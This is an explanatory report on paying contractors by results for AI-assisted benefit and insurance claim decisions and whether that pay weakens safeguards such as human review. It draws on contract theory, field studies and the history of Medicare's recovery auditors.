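# Payment-by-results contracts for AI deployment and the pressure to weaken safeguards

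## What payment by results is and which safeguards are at stake

Payment by results is a way of buying a service in which some or all of the contractor's pay depends on a measured result rather than on the time or cost of the work. Public bodies have bought job placement, prisoner rehabilitation and foreign aid this way, and have begun to buy artificial intelligence this way too. Suppose a public health insurer hires a firm to check claims for treatment. The firm's AI system reads each claim and the medical records behind it, then proposes that the insurer pay or refuse. The firm might earn a fee for each claim it closes, or a percentage of the money the insurer saves when a claim is refused. Under either contract, the firm loses money when a staff doctor spends time on a doubtful case. Under the second, it also loses its fee if the doctor sides with the patient. Medicare, the US public health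 insurance programme for older and disabled people, already uses the second kind of contract. Companies in its WISeR pilot can earn a share of the savings from services they deny, according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model*. The question is whether firms paid in these ways cut back on checks by doctors, and whether the payment is the cause.

*Outcome-based payment schemes* (2015), by the UK's National Audit Office, traces payment by results to nineteenth-century schools and counts 52 British schemes across six government departments, together worth at least £15 billion. The share of payment that depended on results ranged from 9 per cent in an education programme in Rwanda to 100 per cent in a pilot to cut reoffending among people leaving Peterborough prison. The auditors use the term only for schemes that pay for outcomes, such as getting unemployed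 people back into work. They exclude the tariffs that hospitals earn per procedure, although the National Health Service has also called those payment by results. The broader meaning, which covers any measured result, suits AI contracts better, since much of the dispute is over which result the purchaser pays for.

American purchasing policy is moving towards contracts of this general kind. In his April 2026 executive order, *Promoting Efficiency, Accountability, and Performance in Federal Contracting*, President Trump complained of "weak performance incentives" in federal procurement. Under the *FAR Overhaul*, the current purchasing rules for US agencies, fixed-price contracts are the default and agency heads must approve most large contracts of other types. A fixed-price contract with incentives tied only to something other than cost does not need that approval. The Open Contracting Partnership's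 *Best practices in AI procurement* (2026), a one-page guide for public buyers, also recommends paying for measurable outcomes, along with insisting on human oversight. The penalties it recommends apply to uptime, defects and response times, so a buyer who followed it exactly would tie payment to outcomes but not to oversight.

### How the forms of payment differ

Most contracts fit one equation:

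Pay = F + (r × M) − D

The contractor's pay is F + rM − D, where F is a fixed amount paid regardless of results, M is the measured result, r is the rate paid per unit of M, and D is the total deducted for poor work or for results that turn out to be false. Its profit is this pay minus its own costs. The pressure on safeguards depends on how profit changes when the contractor closes one more claim, or spends one more hour on a claim it could already have closed.

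Under cost reimbursement, r is zero and the purchaser repays the contractor's allowable costs up to a ceiling, often with a fee on top. Extra hours therefore cost the contractor nothing, whether they are spent on care or wasted. US agencies may use this kind of contract only when they cannot define the work, or estimate its cost, well enough for a fixed price. They may never pay a fee set as a percentage of the contractor's costs, which would raise the contractor's profit with every additional dollar spent.

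A fixed fee also has r at zero, but the contractor bears its own costs and keeps whatever it does not spend. Under a fee per case, or throughput payment, M is the number of cases handled. AI vendors' usage pricing is a related form. *GSA unveils new, token-based OneGov discount with OpenAI* (Robles, 2026) reports that OpenAI's discount for US agencies has moved from a flat fee to a charge based on tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. A token charge depends on the amount of computing, whether or not any case closes.

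In a share-of-savings contract, also called a contingency fee or commission, M is the money that the purchaser recovers or does not spend, and r is a percentage. When a contract pays for a later outcome, the purchaser pays after the service has had its effect. The British Work Programme, which began in 2011, paid contractors largely for getting long-term unemployed people into lasting work (National Audit Office, *The Work Programme*, 2014). At first contractors also earned an "attachment fee" for each person who joined, but the government had phased this out by April 2014, and contractors then bore more of the risk.

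Small charities seldom have the capital to wait for an outcome. In a social impact bond, such as the Peterborough prison pilot, outside investors fund the service and recover their money only if it achieves results. The purchaser's equation stays the same, but the investors bear the loss if M is low.

These forms differ widely, as an example with invented numbers for the claims firm illustrates. A claim is worth $1,000, and a doctor's review of it costs the firm $30.

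| Form of payment | Extra pay for refusing the claim instead of approving it | Who bears the $30 review |
|---|---|---|
| Cost reimbursement | None | The purchaser |
| Fixed fee | None | The firm |
| Fee per case, at $40 | None | The firm, out of the $40 |
| Share of savings, at 20% | $200 | The firm |
| Later outcome, such as the patient's health after a year | None, unless the refusal changes the outcome | The firm, which recovers it only if the outcome is good |
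| Social impact bond | As for a later outcome | The investors, until the outcome is known |

Only a share of savings pays the firm specifically for refusing claims. A fee per case rewards whichever decision is quicker. That may well be a careless approval if a refusal needs a doctor's signature and a letter, but it will be a rejection if the firm can reject a claim for a missing form. A fixed fee does not depend on any measured result, yet the firm still saves $30 each time it skips the doctor. A purchaser that switches from payment by results to a fixed fee therefore stops rewarding refusals, but the firm still gains by rushing.

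### Outputs, savings and outcomes

The British aid department distinguished outputs, which a programme delivers in the short term, from outcomes, which are the effects that follow. In a teacher-training programme, for example, the trained teachers are the output and better learning among children is the outcome. Even under a well-meant contract, a programme can deliver its outputs without achieving the intended outcomes. The National Audit Office pointed out that one of the department's programmes in Tanzania aimed to reduce malaria but paid for the number of bed nets handed out.

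AI vendors use the word more loosely. The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works* describes contracts in which major customers pay only when the system completes a task, such as handling a customer support interaction. The industry calls this outcome-based pricing. On the aid department's scale, a handled interaction is an output, much like the bed net, and so is a closed benefits case. The purchaser can see that the matter has left the queue, but someone has to check separately whether the person got the right answer.

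Savings are easy to count and matter to the purchaser, but refusing a claim saves the same sum whether the refusal is correct or wrongful. A wrongful refusal is a decision that denies, stops or cuts something the person was entitled to. It appears in the accounts as a saving unless someone challenges it and wins. The purchaser also has to guess what it would have spent without the contractor, because some of the refused claims would have failed anyway.

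Outcomes are even harder to attribute to the contractor. When the British government designed the Work Programme, it assumed that 28 per cent of participants would find work without help and that the programme would raise this to 36 per cent. On those figures, 28 of every 36 successes would have happened anyway. The 28 per cent estimate also proved too high. Having a person still in work a year later is closer to what the public wants than a closed file, but that outcome takes longer to appear and may be due to the state of the economy.

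### The safeguards and what they cost

A safeguard is a step that protects the person whom a decision affects. The most common one in arguments about AI is human review, in which a qualified person examines the case before a refusal takes effect and can change the answer. In the invented contract above, the review costs $30 in time. If the doctor turns one proposed refusal in ten into an approval, a firm on a 20 per cent share also loses an average of $20 in fees per case, so each review costs it $50, compared with $30 for a firm on a fixed fee.

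Notice with reasons means telling the person what the decision was, why it was made, and how to object. A letter is cheap to produce, but a good one can cost a contractor paid for refusals money because it helps patients respond to the refusal. A patient who learns that one scan report was missing can send it in. The next step is often internal reconsideration, where the contractor reviews its own decision, commonly for no second fee. In the WISeR pilot, for instance, the contractor bears the cost of every resubmission and can earn only one payment per patient for a given service, according to the *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare.

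An independent appeal moves the decision from the contractor to a tribunal or another outside body. The contractor has to assemble the file and may lose its fee. It also often informs people, by letter, that they can appeal.

Caution in uncertain cases is harder to see from outside. It means holding a case open, asking for more records or passing it to a person when there is too little evidence. A firm earns nothing from an open case under throughput or share-of-savings payment. In an AI system, this caution can depend on one setting, the confidence level above which the system closes a case unaided. A firm can change that setting without changing its published procedure.

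### Distortions and corrections

Creaming is concentrating on the people most likely to produce a paid result, and parking is neglecting the rest. Both terms come from employment schemes, where some people need a phone call to find work and others need two years of support, but the contractor may earn a similar sum for either. The Work Programme offered higher payments for people in groups that officials judged harder to help, to give contractors a reason to help them. A claims contractor could cream and park by scrutinising expensive claims with untidy paperwork and leaving medically complicated ones to wait.

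Purchasers have two main ways to reduce payments through the deduction term, D. Clawback takes back a payment when the decision that earned it is overturned on appeal, or when the result proves false. It works only when somebody finds the error and acts on it. In the Work Programme, officials checked a sample of claims for people placed in jobs, projected the error rate across all such claims and cut payments to match. The National Audit Office put the saving at £21 million by March 2014. For the later payments, which rewarded keeping people in work, officials estimated the invalid share but did not claw it back, and lost about £11 million over the same period. Clawback also takes back no more than the original payment. A firm that loses a $200 fee for a refusal ends up where it would have been had it approved the claim, apart from the cost of the dispute.

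A quality adjustment raises or lowers pay according to measured accuracy, timeliness or service. Under US contracting rules, agencies that pay a discretionary "award fee" must withhold all of it if the contractor's overall performance is below satisfactory. The choice of measure matters as much as the size of the cut. Accuracy and speed are often combined in one score, as in the score that adjusts WISeR payments, and a contractor can improve its speed by giving up some of the caution that accuracy needs. The same rules include a warning to contracting officers that a contract focused on one goal "may jeopardize control over the others".

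The reversal rate is the share of challenged decisions that are overturned, not the share of all decisions. Suppose the claims firm refuses 1,000 claims, patients challenge 50 of those refusals, and 40 of the challenges succeed. The reversal rate is 80 per cent, but only 4 per cent of all refusals are overturned. Neither figure is the rate of wrongful refusal. People with strong cases are probably more likely to challenge, which raises the first figure, and many people with good cases never challenge, which lowers the second. Clawback depends on the second figure, so if the firm earned $200,000 in fees for the 1,000 refusals, it would return $8,000. If 150 of the refusals were in fact wrong, the firm would keep its fee on 110 of them.

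### Four views

One view is that payment by results weakens safeguards, because each safeguard takes up the contractor's time or reduces its fees, and the contract pays for none of them. Defenders of the method, including CMS in its account of WISeR, reply that a well-designed contract protects safeguards by using audits, clawback and quality adjustments to make wrongful refusals unprofitable. Others think the payment method matters less than causes such as strict rules, tight budgets and officials' own targets, which can produce wrongful refusals even where no contractor profits from them. A fourth view is that purchasers should not pay by result for some decisions, however well they draft the contract.

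## The case that paying for results weakens safeguards

The argument is that payment by results weakens safeguards even when contractors are honest, because safeguards cost the contractor money and are hard for the purchaser to measure. The purchaser can count closed cases and money saved, but it can seldom tell whether a reviewer read the file. A contractor that wants to earn more will therefore move staff and attention towards whatever the purchaser counts. In most markets customers would notice and go elsewhere, but here the customer is a public body, and the person who is wrongly refused did not choose the contractor and cannot dismiss it. Economists developed most of this reasoning between 1991 and 2003 to explain the work of teachers, prisons and government officials, and every part of it has exceptions.

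### What a check costs

Suppose a benefits decision takes 4 minutes without a check and 10 minutes with one, and staff time costs $1 a minute. The check cuts the error rate from 15 per cent to 5 per cent. A contractor that skips it saves $6 per case and makes 0.10 more errors per case. Skipping is therefore profitable unless the purchaser deducts at least $60 for each error it finds ($6 ÷ 0.10), or more if it misses some. Over 1,000 cases, the contractor saves $6,000 and makes 100 more errors. If each of those errors wrongly denies someone $1,000, claimants lose $100,000.

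How much paying per case adds to the incentive to skip checks depends on the contractor's workload. If the number of cases is set, skipping checks saves the contractor the same $6 under a fixed fee as under a fee per case. If the contractor has a backlog and too few staff, skipping checks also frees time for more paid cases. A reviewer can finish 6 checked cases in an hour, or 15 unchecked ones. At $20 a case, skipping checks brings in $180 more per hour and produces 1.95 more errors, so the deduction has to reach about $92 per error to cancel that gain. At $40 a case, it has to reach about $185.

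Paying the contractor a share of savings makes skipping the check more attractive, even without a backlog. If the additional errors are all wrongful refusals, and each earns the contractor $200, then skipping the check is worth $26 per case. To offset that gain, the deduction must rise from $60 to $260 to cover the $200 fee.

Evidence from US patent examiners suggests that hurried reviewers make more mistakes. Frakes and Wasserman, in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed examiners through promotions that left them less time for each application. Using more than a million applications decided between 2002 and 2012, they estimated that halving an examiner's time raised the share of patents granted by as much as 10 to 19 percentage points. Examiners with less time searched less for earlier inventions, and the inventors whose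 patents they granted succeeded less often at the European and Japanese patent offices, which spend more on each application. The examiners received no bonus for granting patents. They leaned towards granting because an examiner who cannot set out grounds for rejection must grant the patent. A hurried benefits reviewer who must refuse any claim that lacks proof would presumably lean towards refusal.

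A contractor will check its work even without a deduction if each mistake costs it $60 or more in unpaid rework. WISeR's rule that contractors bear the cost of resubmissions creates some of this incentive, but only when the patient or doctor resubmits the request.

### Effort moves to the measured task

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a dispute over whether to pay American teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected this to make teachers work harder, while opponents expected teachers to neglect curiosity and creative thinking in favour of the basic skills in the tests. Standard economic models of pay included only one task, so they could not represent this worry.

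In a two-task version, a contractor puts effort t₁ into closing cases and t₂ into careful checking. The purchaser can measure only the first, so pay is F + r × t₁, give or take some measurement error. The total cost of effort to the contractor is C(t₁, t₂). It raises each kind of effort until one more unit costs as much as it earns:

C₁ = r and C₂ = 0

Here C₁ and C₂ are the costs of one more unit of each kind of effort. The contractor may still do some checking under the second condition. Holmstrom and Milgrom assumed that people will do a certain amount of work without any incentive, because they take some pleasure in it. Professional norms have a similar effect, so a doctor may read the file properly because that is how doctors work.

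The effect of a higher r on checking depends on a third quantity, C₁₂, which is the rate at which the cost of an added unit of checking rises as the contractor closes more cases. C₁₂ is positive when the two tasks compete, for instance for the same staff hours. Each added unit of t₁ then reduces t₂ by C₁₂/C₂₂, where C₂₂ is the rate at which the cost of an added unit of checking rises as the contractor does more checking.

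In an invented example, the contractor puts one unit of effort into each task when r is zero, and C₁₁ and C₂₂ both equal 1. If the tasks compete, with C₁₂ at 0.5, raising r to 0.6 increases effort on closing cases to 1.8 units and cuts effort on checking to 0.6. If the tasks help each other, with C₁₂ at −0.5, effort on closing cases still rises to 1.8, but effort on checking rises to 1.4. The second pattern is possible in claims work, because a reviewer who has organised the evidence to decide quickly can also write a better letter explaining the decision.

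The purchaser's best rate follows from the same quantities. Leaving out the contractor's dislike of risk, which lowers the rate further, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula is:

r = B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂

B₁ is the value to the purchaser of one more unit of case-closing, and B₂ is the value of one more unit of checking. Suppose B₁ is 1 and B₂ is 2. If the tasks compete as above, the best rate is zero, even though closing cases is valuable and the purchaser can measure it. If B₂ is 3 instead, the best rate is negative, so the purchaser should charge the contractor for each closure. But if the tasks help each other and B₂ is 2, the best rate is 2, twice what a closure is worth on its own.

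Holmstrom and Milgrom also proved a more extreme result, using the example of a builder remodelling a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not the builder's attention to detail, and the job is worthless without that attention. Time spent on one takes time away from the other. Any bonus for punctuality then leads the builder to put all their effort into finishing on time, so a fixed price is best even if the builder does not mind risk. Few real jobs are so extreme, and the result depends on the builder being willing to do decent work for a flat sum. Professional norms are therefore consistent with the theory, because they supply the unpaid care that a strong incentive can displace.

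*Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in five Chinese firms that made clocks, alarms and GPS devices. The researchers offered workers a bonus for output, worth about 40 per cent of base pay. They also hired inspectors who secretly traced every defect to the worker responsible, which the workers believed nobody could do. Output rose by 25.6 per cent and the defect rate by 61.3 per cent. Almost all of the increase in defects came from workers normally paid a flat hourly wage. Their output rose by about half and their defect rate nearly doubled, while workers already on piece rates produced 4.9 per cent more with no significant change in defects. If contractors respond in the same way, a purchaser takes a bigger risk when it first moves from a fixed fee to paying per case than when it raises an existing rate.

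Other field experiments have found no loss of quality when employers paid for quantity. Hong and colleagues point out that in most earlier studies the employer could see the quality of the work and expected to keep the same workers. Factory workers on a temporary bonus also differ greatly from doctors reviewing claims. The experiment is good evidence that effort can shift from quality to quantity when nobody can trace bad work to the person who did it, but it is little evidence of how far a profession with its own standards would allow this.

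Weak incentives are one remedy in the theory, and dividing up the tasks is another. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that an employer should give the tasks that are easiest to measure to one worker and the rest to another, and tie the first worker's pay more strongly to results. In claims work, that would mean having someone other than the firm paid for closing cases do the checks.

### Savings that break no rule

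*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) examines what happens when a purchaser cannot write every safeguard into the contract. In its model, a contractor runs a service, such as a prison, for a fixed price and can look for ways to cut costs and ways to improve quality. Effort e spent on cutting costs saves c(e) but lowers quality by b(e). Neither change breaches the contract, because nobody could list every relevant detail in advance.

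The public would want cost-cutting to stop when the next unit of effort, which itself costs 1, no longer brings a net gain:

c′(e) − b′(e) = 1

The contractor keeps cutting until c′(e) = 1. This condition omits the damage to quality, because the contractor keeps the saving and somebody else bears the harm, so the contractor cuts too far. In the checking example, the saving is $6 per case and the harm is $100, if each error costs a claimant $1,000. Hart and colleagues assumed that the harm never exceeds the saving to keep the model simple, although they mentioned untrained prison guards as a possible real exception.

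The price in this model is fixed, so the temptation to weaken safeguards does not come from payment by results. Holmstrom and Milgrom could recommend fixed pay because the people in their model will do some careful work without extra pay, whereas a firm has to pay its reviewers for every minute.

In Hart and colleagues' model, private provision is always cheaper than public provision, but its quality may be higher or lower. A government employee needs permission to cut costs, and so takes the harm into account, but has little reason to improve anything. A contractor has more reason to find improvements because it can sell them to the government. Hart and colleagues favoured private refuse collection, where cost-cutting does little damage, and opposed private maximum-security prisons.

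Prison contracts also show that some safeguards are easier to specify than others. The American Correctional Association had 463 standards for adult prisons, and those on food covered the number of meals and the calories in them. The standard on the use of force mostly required a written policy allowing force only as a last resort, and a report afterwards. A clause requiring "human review" of AI decisions has the same weakness. The purchaser can verify that a qualified person opened the file and time how long it stayed open, but cannot easily specify how much thought the person should give it.

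Hart and colleagues acknowledged that their evidence from prisons was thin. One private prison in Tennessee reported 214 injuries over fifteen months, against 21 and 51 at two state prisons, but the prisons may have counted injuries differently. At an immigration detention centre in New Jersey, the contract specified what kinds of staff the firm should hire, and the firm met those terms with guards whose experience was in guarding warehouse goods. It broke the contract's terms on training, and a riot followed in 1995.

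*The Quality and Efficiency of Public and Private Firms* (Knutsson and Tyrefors, 2022) provides a much stronger test. It compares private and public ambulance crews in Stockholm County, where dispatchers generally send the nearest ambulance, whoever owns it, so chance largely decides which kind a patient gets. The private firms received a fixed annual payment and risked fines if their crews set off too slowly. Their crews responded 8 per cent faster than the public ones, but their patients had a 1.4 per cent higher risk of dying within three years, an increase of 0.42 percentage points on a base of 31 per cent. They also left 32 per cent more patients at home.

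The firms earned the same however many patients they carried, so they had nothing to gain directly from leaving patients at home. Knutsson and Tyrefors attribute the deaths to cheaper staffing, with longer hours, more temporary workers and less training. This fits Hart and colleagues' theory closely, but it is weaker evidence against payment by results, because the only payments tied to performance were fines, capped at 3 per cent of the contract's value. Tyrefors is examining whether stricter requirements in later contracts can solve the problem in *Procure Better*, a follow-up project at IFN, a Swedish research institute.

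By contrast, privatization and the competition that came with it significantly improved survival in the same country's elderly care, according to an excerpt from *Privatization and Quality* (Bergman, Johansson and colleagues, 2014) on the blog Healthcare Economist. The study compared death rates between 1990 and 2009 as services opened to private providers. Knutsson and Tyrefors suggest that choice may explain the difference, because patients don't choose their ambulance. Hart and colleagues had similarly argued that a contractor loses money by letting quality fall when people can judge it and go elsewhere. Like an ambulance patient, someone whose claim an AI system refuses can't choose the provider, because the purchaser has already chosen the firm.

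### Errors that nobody reports

Public bodies often rely on complaints to find mistakes because their customers cannot go elsewhere. Prendergast (2003), in *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency*, showed why complaints give a biased picture of those mistakes. People who wrongly receive a benefit have no reason to report the error, and people wrongly refused one will stay silent if complaining takes too much time, money or effort.

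Prendergast was mainly interested in how officials respond. Suppose an official who is right nine times out of ten thinks a claim should fail, and supervisors investigate every complaint but check only 5 per cent of approvals. Refusing the claim carries a 10 per cent chance of being wrong and facing a penalty. Approving it is probably wrong but carries only a 4.5 per cent chance of a penalty (0.9 × 0.05), so approving is safer. To make honest refusal worthwhile, supervisors would have to check at least 11 per cent of approvals or ignore some complaints. Prendergast found that the best policy does both, and that this biases oversight against claimants, even those with good grounds to complain.

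So salaried officials overseen through complaints tend to approve too many claims, the opposite of what critics of payment by results fear. But Prendergast assumed that benefit officials earn no reward for denying claims, whereas a contractor paid a share of the savings does earn one. If claimants also struggle to complain, because they are ill or cannot understand the refusal letter, wrongful refusals go unreported, as wrongful approvals do. The contractor then risks almost nothing by refusing and still earns the fee.

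An easy appeals process reverses much of this effect, because a contractor that expects most wrongly refused people to appeal has a reason to be wary of refusing them. But the number who appeal depends partly on the refusal letter, which the contractor often writes.

### Reputation and renewal

Contractors usually want further contracts, and a firm known for careless refusals might lose them. Andreyanov, Decarolis and colleagues (2023), in *Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes*, studied how much that prospect is worth. Acea, the utility that supplies Rome's electricity, hired firms to maintain its grid and awarded the work on price alone. In 2007, after several fatal accidents, it began auditing work sites on 136 safety and quality items. At first the firms complied with 25 per cent of them.

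Acea then announced that audit results would count for 25 per cent of the score in future auctions, and price for the other 75. Compliance passed 80 per cent before the first such auction and later settled at about 90 per cent. Power cuts became rarer and shorter than at comparable utilities, and Acea paid virtually nothing extra. The hope of future work had evidently done little for safety while Acea awarded contracts on price, but it became effective once Acea measured safety and made later contracts depend on it.

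The firms improved most on the items that carried the most weight in the score, much as Holmstrom and Milgrom would have predicted. Acea could also inspect nearly everything it cared about, from the machinery on a site to the legal status of the workers. A purchaser of AI-assisted decisions would have to find something equally visible that indicated careful review, and keep the system in place over its suppliers' objections. Acea's bidders, whose profits fell under the scoring rule, opposed it so strongly that the company eventually dropped it.

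## The case that a well-designed contract can protect safeguards

Supporters of payment by results argue that the alternatives give contractors poor incentives. A firm on a fixed fee earns the same however hard it works, and a firm that recovers its costs has no reason to keep them down. Payment by results moves the risk to the contractor, which loses money if it achieves nothing. On this view, skipped checks and careless refusals come from contracts that pay for the wrong thing. A purchaser that wants accurate decisions can make accuracy one of the results it pays for.

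The check in the earlier example cost $6 per case and cut the error rate from 15 per cent to 5 per cent. Suppose the purchaser pays $80 for each correct decision and nothing for a wrong one. The firm then earns an average of $68 per case without the check and $76 with it, so spending $6 on the check raises its revenue by $8. To avoid re-examining every case, the purchaser can hire an independent reviewer to redo a random 100 out of every 1,000, then apply the accuracy rate in that sample to the whole batch. A random sample also catches errors that nobody complains about, the weakness Prendergast identified in oversight through complaints. This method requires a reviewer who can recognise a correct decision.

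Payment by results may also fund some checking that would otherwise never happen. Medicare manually reviews fewer than 0.3 per cent of the claims it receives, according to CMS's *Recovery Auditing in Medicare for Fiscal Year 2014*. Some of the firms that do this work are paid from the money they recover. *Medicare* (2016), from the US Congress's audit office, GAO, points out that this lets the programme review more claims without a larger budget.

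### Medicare's recovery auditors

Recovery audit contractors are private firms that review claims Medicare has already paid and look for overpayments, such as a duplicate bill or an unnecessary hospital stay. The firm's software flags suspicious claims, and a nurse or billing specialist reads the patient's records when a case calls for judgement. If the firm finds an overpayment, Medicare takes the money back from the hospital or doctor and gives the firm a percentage. This is a share-of-savings payment, but the patient has already been treated, so a wrong finding costs the hospital or doctor money and does not deny the patient care.

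Congress ordered a trial, which ran from March 2005 to March 2008. The firms found $980 million in overpayments, and CMS paid them $187 million in fees, according to GAO's *Medicare Recovery Audit Contracting* (2010). Providers, such as hospitals and doctors, can appeal through five levels, the third of which is a hearing before a judge. During the trial, a firm gave up its fee if it lost at the first level but kept it if it lost at a later one. CMS chose this rule partly to persuade companies to take part. Providers told GAO that the rule led firms to make questionable findings, because they could keep their fees even after losing before a judge.

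The firms did not have to employ a doctor, and CMS did little to check their decisions. Appeals piled up, and one contractor that handled first-level appeals traced 99 per cent of its 2008 workload on hospital and similar claims to the recovery auditors. By August 2008 providers had overturned 7.6 per cent of the overpayment findings, and many appeals were still undecided.

### How CMS redesigned the contract

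Congress then made the programme national, and CMS changed the terms before the new firms began work in 2009. A later contract, in CMS's *Statement of Work* for recovery auditors, goes further.

| Term | Trial, 2005–2008 | National programme from 2009 | Later contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee on an overturned finding | Firm keeps it if the finding falls at levels two to five | Firm refunds it at any level | Firm refunds it at any level |
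| When the firm earns its fee | When Medicare collects the money | When Medicare collects the money | After the second appeal level, or once the provider has let the deadline pass |
| Independent accuracy check | Only of proposed audit topics, in the last seven months | 100 random claims per firm each month, with a first-year target of 90% | Monthly, with 95% expected and a bonus above that |
| Doctor on staff | Optional | Compulsory | Compulsory |

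The refund removes the profit from a finding overturned on appeal, but a doubtful finding can still be worth making. Suppose a firm could challenge a $3,000 payment for a hospital stay and earn a 10 per cent fee, or $300. If the finding has a one-in-three chance of surviving an appeal, it is worth about $100 to a firm that has already read the file, minus the cost of defending it. The later contract raises that cost because the firm must appear as a party in at least half of the cases that reach a judge. The firm must also finance its own work while it waits for the second appeal level.

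The later contract raises the firm's fee on all its findings by 0.2 percentage points for each percentage point of accuracy above 95. A firm with $100 million in findings and a 12 per cent fee could gain one point of accuracy by dropping incorrect findings that make up 1 per cent of its total. It would give up $120,000 in fees, but the bonus on the remaining findings would be worth about $198,000. The firm would therefore earn about $78,000 more, even if no provider would ever have appealed the incorrect findings.

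That calculation assumes the independent reviewer samples only findings. CMS's 2010 plan was to sample from all the claims a firm had reviewed, including those where it found nothing wrong. If fewer than half of the reviewed claims lead to a finding, the firm has to drop at least 2 per cent of its findings to gain one point of accuracy. That costs it $240,000 or more in fees, which is more than the bonus. With 1,200 sampled claims a year, a firm whose true accuracy is 95 per cent could also easily score 94 or 96 by chance.

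A firm with accuracy below 95 per cent has no accuracy bonus to lose, but CMS can end its contract or cut the number of records the firm may request, which reduces the number of reviews it can do. These penalties are at CMS's discretion, so a firm cannot be sure whether it will face them. A second bonus depends on appeals. If providers lose more than 90 per cent of first-level appeals, the firm's fee rises by 0.1 percentage points for each point above 90.

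The later contract also requires the firm to provide some safeguards. The firm's letter must give every reason for the finding in terms the provider can understand. The firm must then give the provider 30 days to dispute the finding and make its medical director available to talk to a doctor from the hospital. It can't bill for a finding if it misapplied the CMS-approved review guidelines or missed its deadline.

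Another change gave the firms a reason to find errors in both directions. Since March 2006 they have earned a fee for spotting underpayments as well as overpayments. In 2014 providers received $173 million for underpayments, while Medicare collected $2.39 billion in overpayments from them. A benefits agency could copy this by paying a contractor to find people wrongly refused benefits.

Fee rates have been a weaker tool for directing the firms' attention. Medical equipment had the highest rate of improper payment of any type of claim, so CMS offered up to 17.5 per cent on it, compared with 9 to 12.5 per cent on most other claims. GAO found that equipment still made up only 3 per cent of the firms' reviews in 2013, while inpatient claims made up 78 per cent. The firms favoured inpatient claims because they earned more from them. Based on the average amounts the firms identified per claim reviewed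 after payment that year, an equipment review earned about $145 in fees even at the top rate, while an inpatient review earned at least $278, before any refunds.

### What the audits did to hospitals and patients

The best evidence on the programme's effects comes from *Monitoring for Waste* (Shi, 2023), later published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*. In 2011 Medicare let the auditors challenge hospital admissions as unnecessary, and audits multiplied. The auditors chose claims that looked wrong, so simply comparing heavily and lightly audited hospitals would be misleading. Shi used two methods to avoid this problem.

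Each of the four firms audited its own region, some far more aggressively than others. Shi's first method was to compare hospitals within 100 miles of a regional border with their neighbours on the other side, before and after 2011. To remove the effect of a firm targeting a particular hospital, Shi predicted each hospital's audit rate from the rate at other hospitals in its state. Where the share of audited admissions was one percentage point higher, admissions fell by 1.9 per cent by 2012, mostly because there were fewer stays of two days or less.

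Medicare saved $24 to $29 for every dollar it spent on the audits. Between 72 and 89 per cent of the savings came from hospital admissions that the audits deterred, and the rest from money the auditors reclaimed. Both ranges depend on how much of the reclaimed money Medicare later gave back in a settlement with hospitals. The auditors earned nothing for the deterred admissions, so Medicare did not pay them for most of what it saved.

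Hospitals spent $178 to $218 on administration for every $1,000 that Medicare saved. Most of the increase in this spending came in a single year, which suggests that hospitals were buying things like software to check admissions against Medicare's rules rather than spending ever more time arguing with auditors.

Shi used a second method to test whether patients were harmed. From 2013, auditors could no longer question the need for a stay that spanned two midnights, counting from the patient's arrival in the emergency department. A patient who arrived at 11 p.m. would pass the second midnight after 25 hours, while one who arrived at 1 a.m. would need 47. Patients who arrived just after midnight therefore had a higher risk of audit, for reasons unrelated to their health. Shi compared Medicare patients who reached Florida emergency departments in the three hours before midnight with those who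 arrived in the three hours after.

Once the rule took effect, hospitals admitted 1.7 per cent fewer of the later arrivals, and these patients were no more likely to return to a hospital within 30 days. Among patients of middling severity, admissions fell by as much as 25 per cent, again with no detectable rise in return visits. But hospitals kept these patients under observation, which Medicare pays for as outpatient care, rather than sending them home. Return visits are also a limited measure of health. Shi found no rise in deaths in a separate analysis, but treats that result as only suggestive because Medicare's claims data record emergency visits unreliably.

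This is good evidence that firms on a share of savings can cut waste without obvious harm to patients, but it does not isolate the effect of the payment method, because Shi compared more auditing with less. GAO compared recovery auditors with a contractor that CMS pays according to its costs. The recovery auditors identified $14 in improper payments for every dollar they received and cost $158 per review, while the other contractor identified $7 and cost $256. However, the recovery auditors could pick the most lucrative claims, while CMS chose the other contractor's topics. GAO's figures also include findings that providers later overturned.

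### How accurate firms can lose so many appeals

In 2013 an independent reviewer agreed with the recovery auditors 96.4 per cent of the time, according to RevCycleIntelligence, a trade news site. In the same year, providers appealed 500,629 claims and won 151,645 of them, as JD Supra's *CMS Issues 2013 RAC Report to Congress* reports. The firms could look careful or careless depending on the denominator:

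| Providers' wins in 2013, as a share of | Rate |
|---|---|
| All overpayment findings | 9.3% |
| All appeals, some claims possibly counted more than once | 18.1% |
| Claims that providers appealed | 30.3% |

The rate can rise further among cases that reach a judge, because providers drop weak cases before then. Suppose a firm makes 1,000 findings and 960 are right. Providers take 60 of the findings to a judge, including 34 of the 40 wrong ones. If the judge decides every case correctly, providers win 57 per cent of the hearings, even though 96 per cent of the firm's findings were right.

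Selection of this kind can't explain why appeals overturned 9.3 per cent of all findings when the reviewer disagreed with only 3.6 per cent of the firms' decisions. The gap may exist partly because the reviewer's sample included claims on which the firms had found nothing wrong. Shi reports that 57 per cent of manual reviews of inpatient stays in 2011 found nothing wrong. If the same share applied in 2013, and every error the reviewer caught was in the other 43 per cent, then about 8.4 per cent of findings were wrong. That is close to 9.3 per cent, but it requires an extreme assumption, and the comparison leaves out any wrong findings that providers never appealed.

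The remaining gap probably reflects real disagreement over what counts as correct. Many of the disputes were about whether a patient needed admission or could have had the same treatment as an outpatient, and a reviewer and a judge can reasonably differ on that. A contract that pays for accuracy therefore has to specify who decides which findings are correct. If the purchaser's reviewer decides, a firm can earn its bonus on findings that would be overturned on appeal.

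Hospitals appealed so many findings on short stays that they helped create a large backlog in Medicare's appeals system. In 2014 CMS offered hospitals 68 per cent of the disputed money if they dropped their cases. The programme returned $1.6 billion to Medicare that year after costs, but CMS's figure leaves out the cost of hearings at the third and fourth levels of appeal, which other bodies paid.

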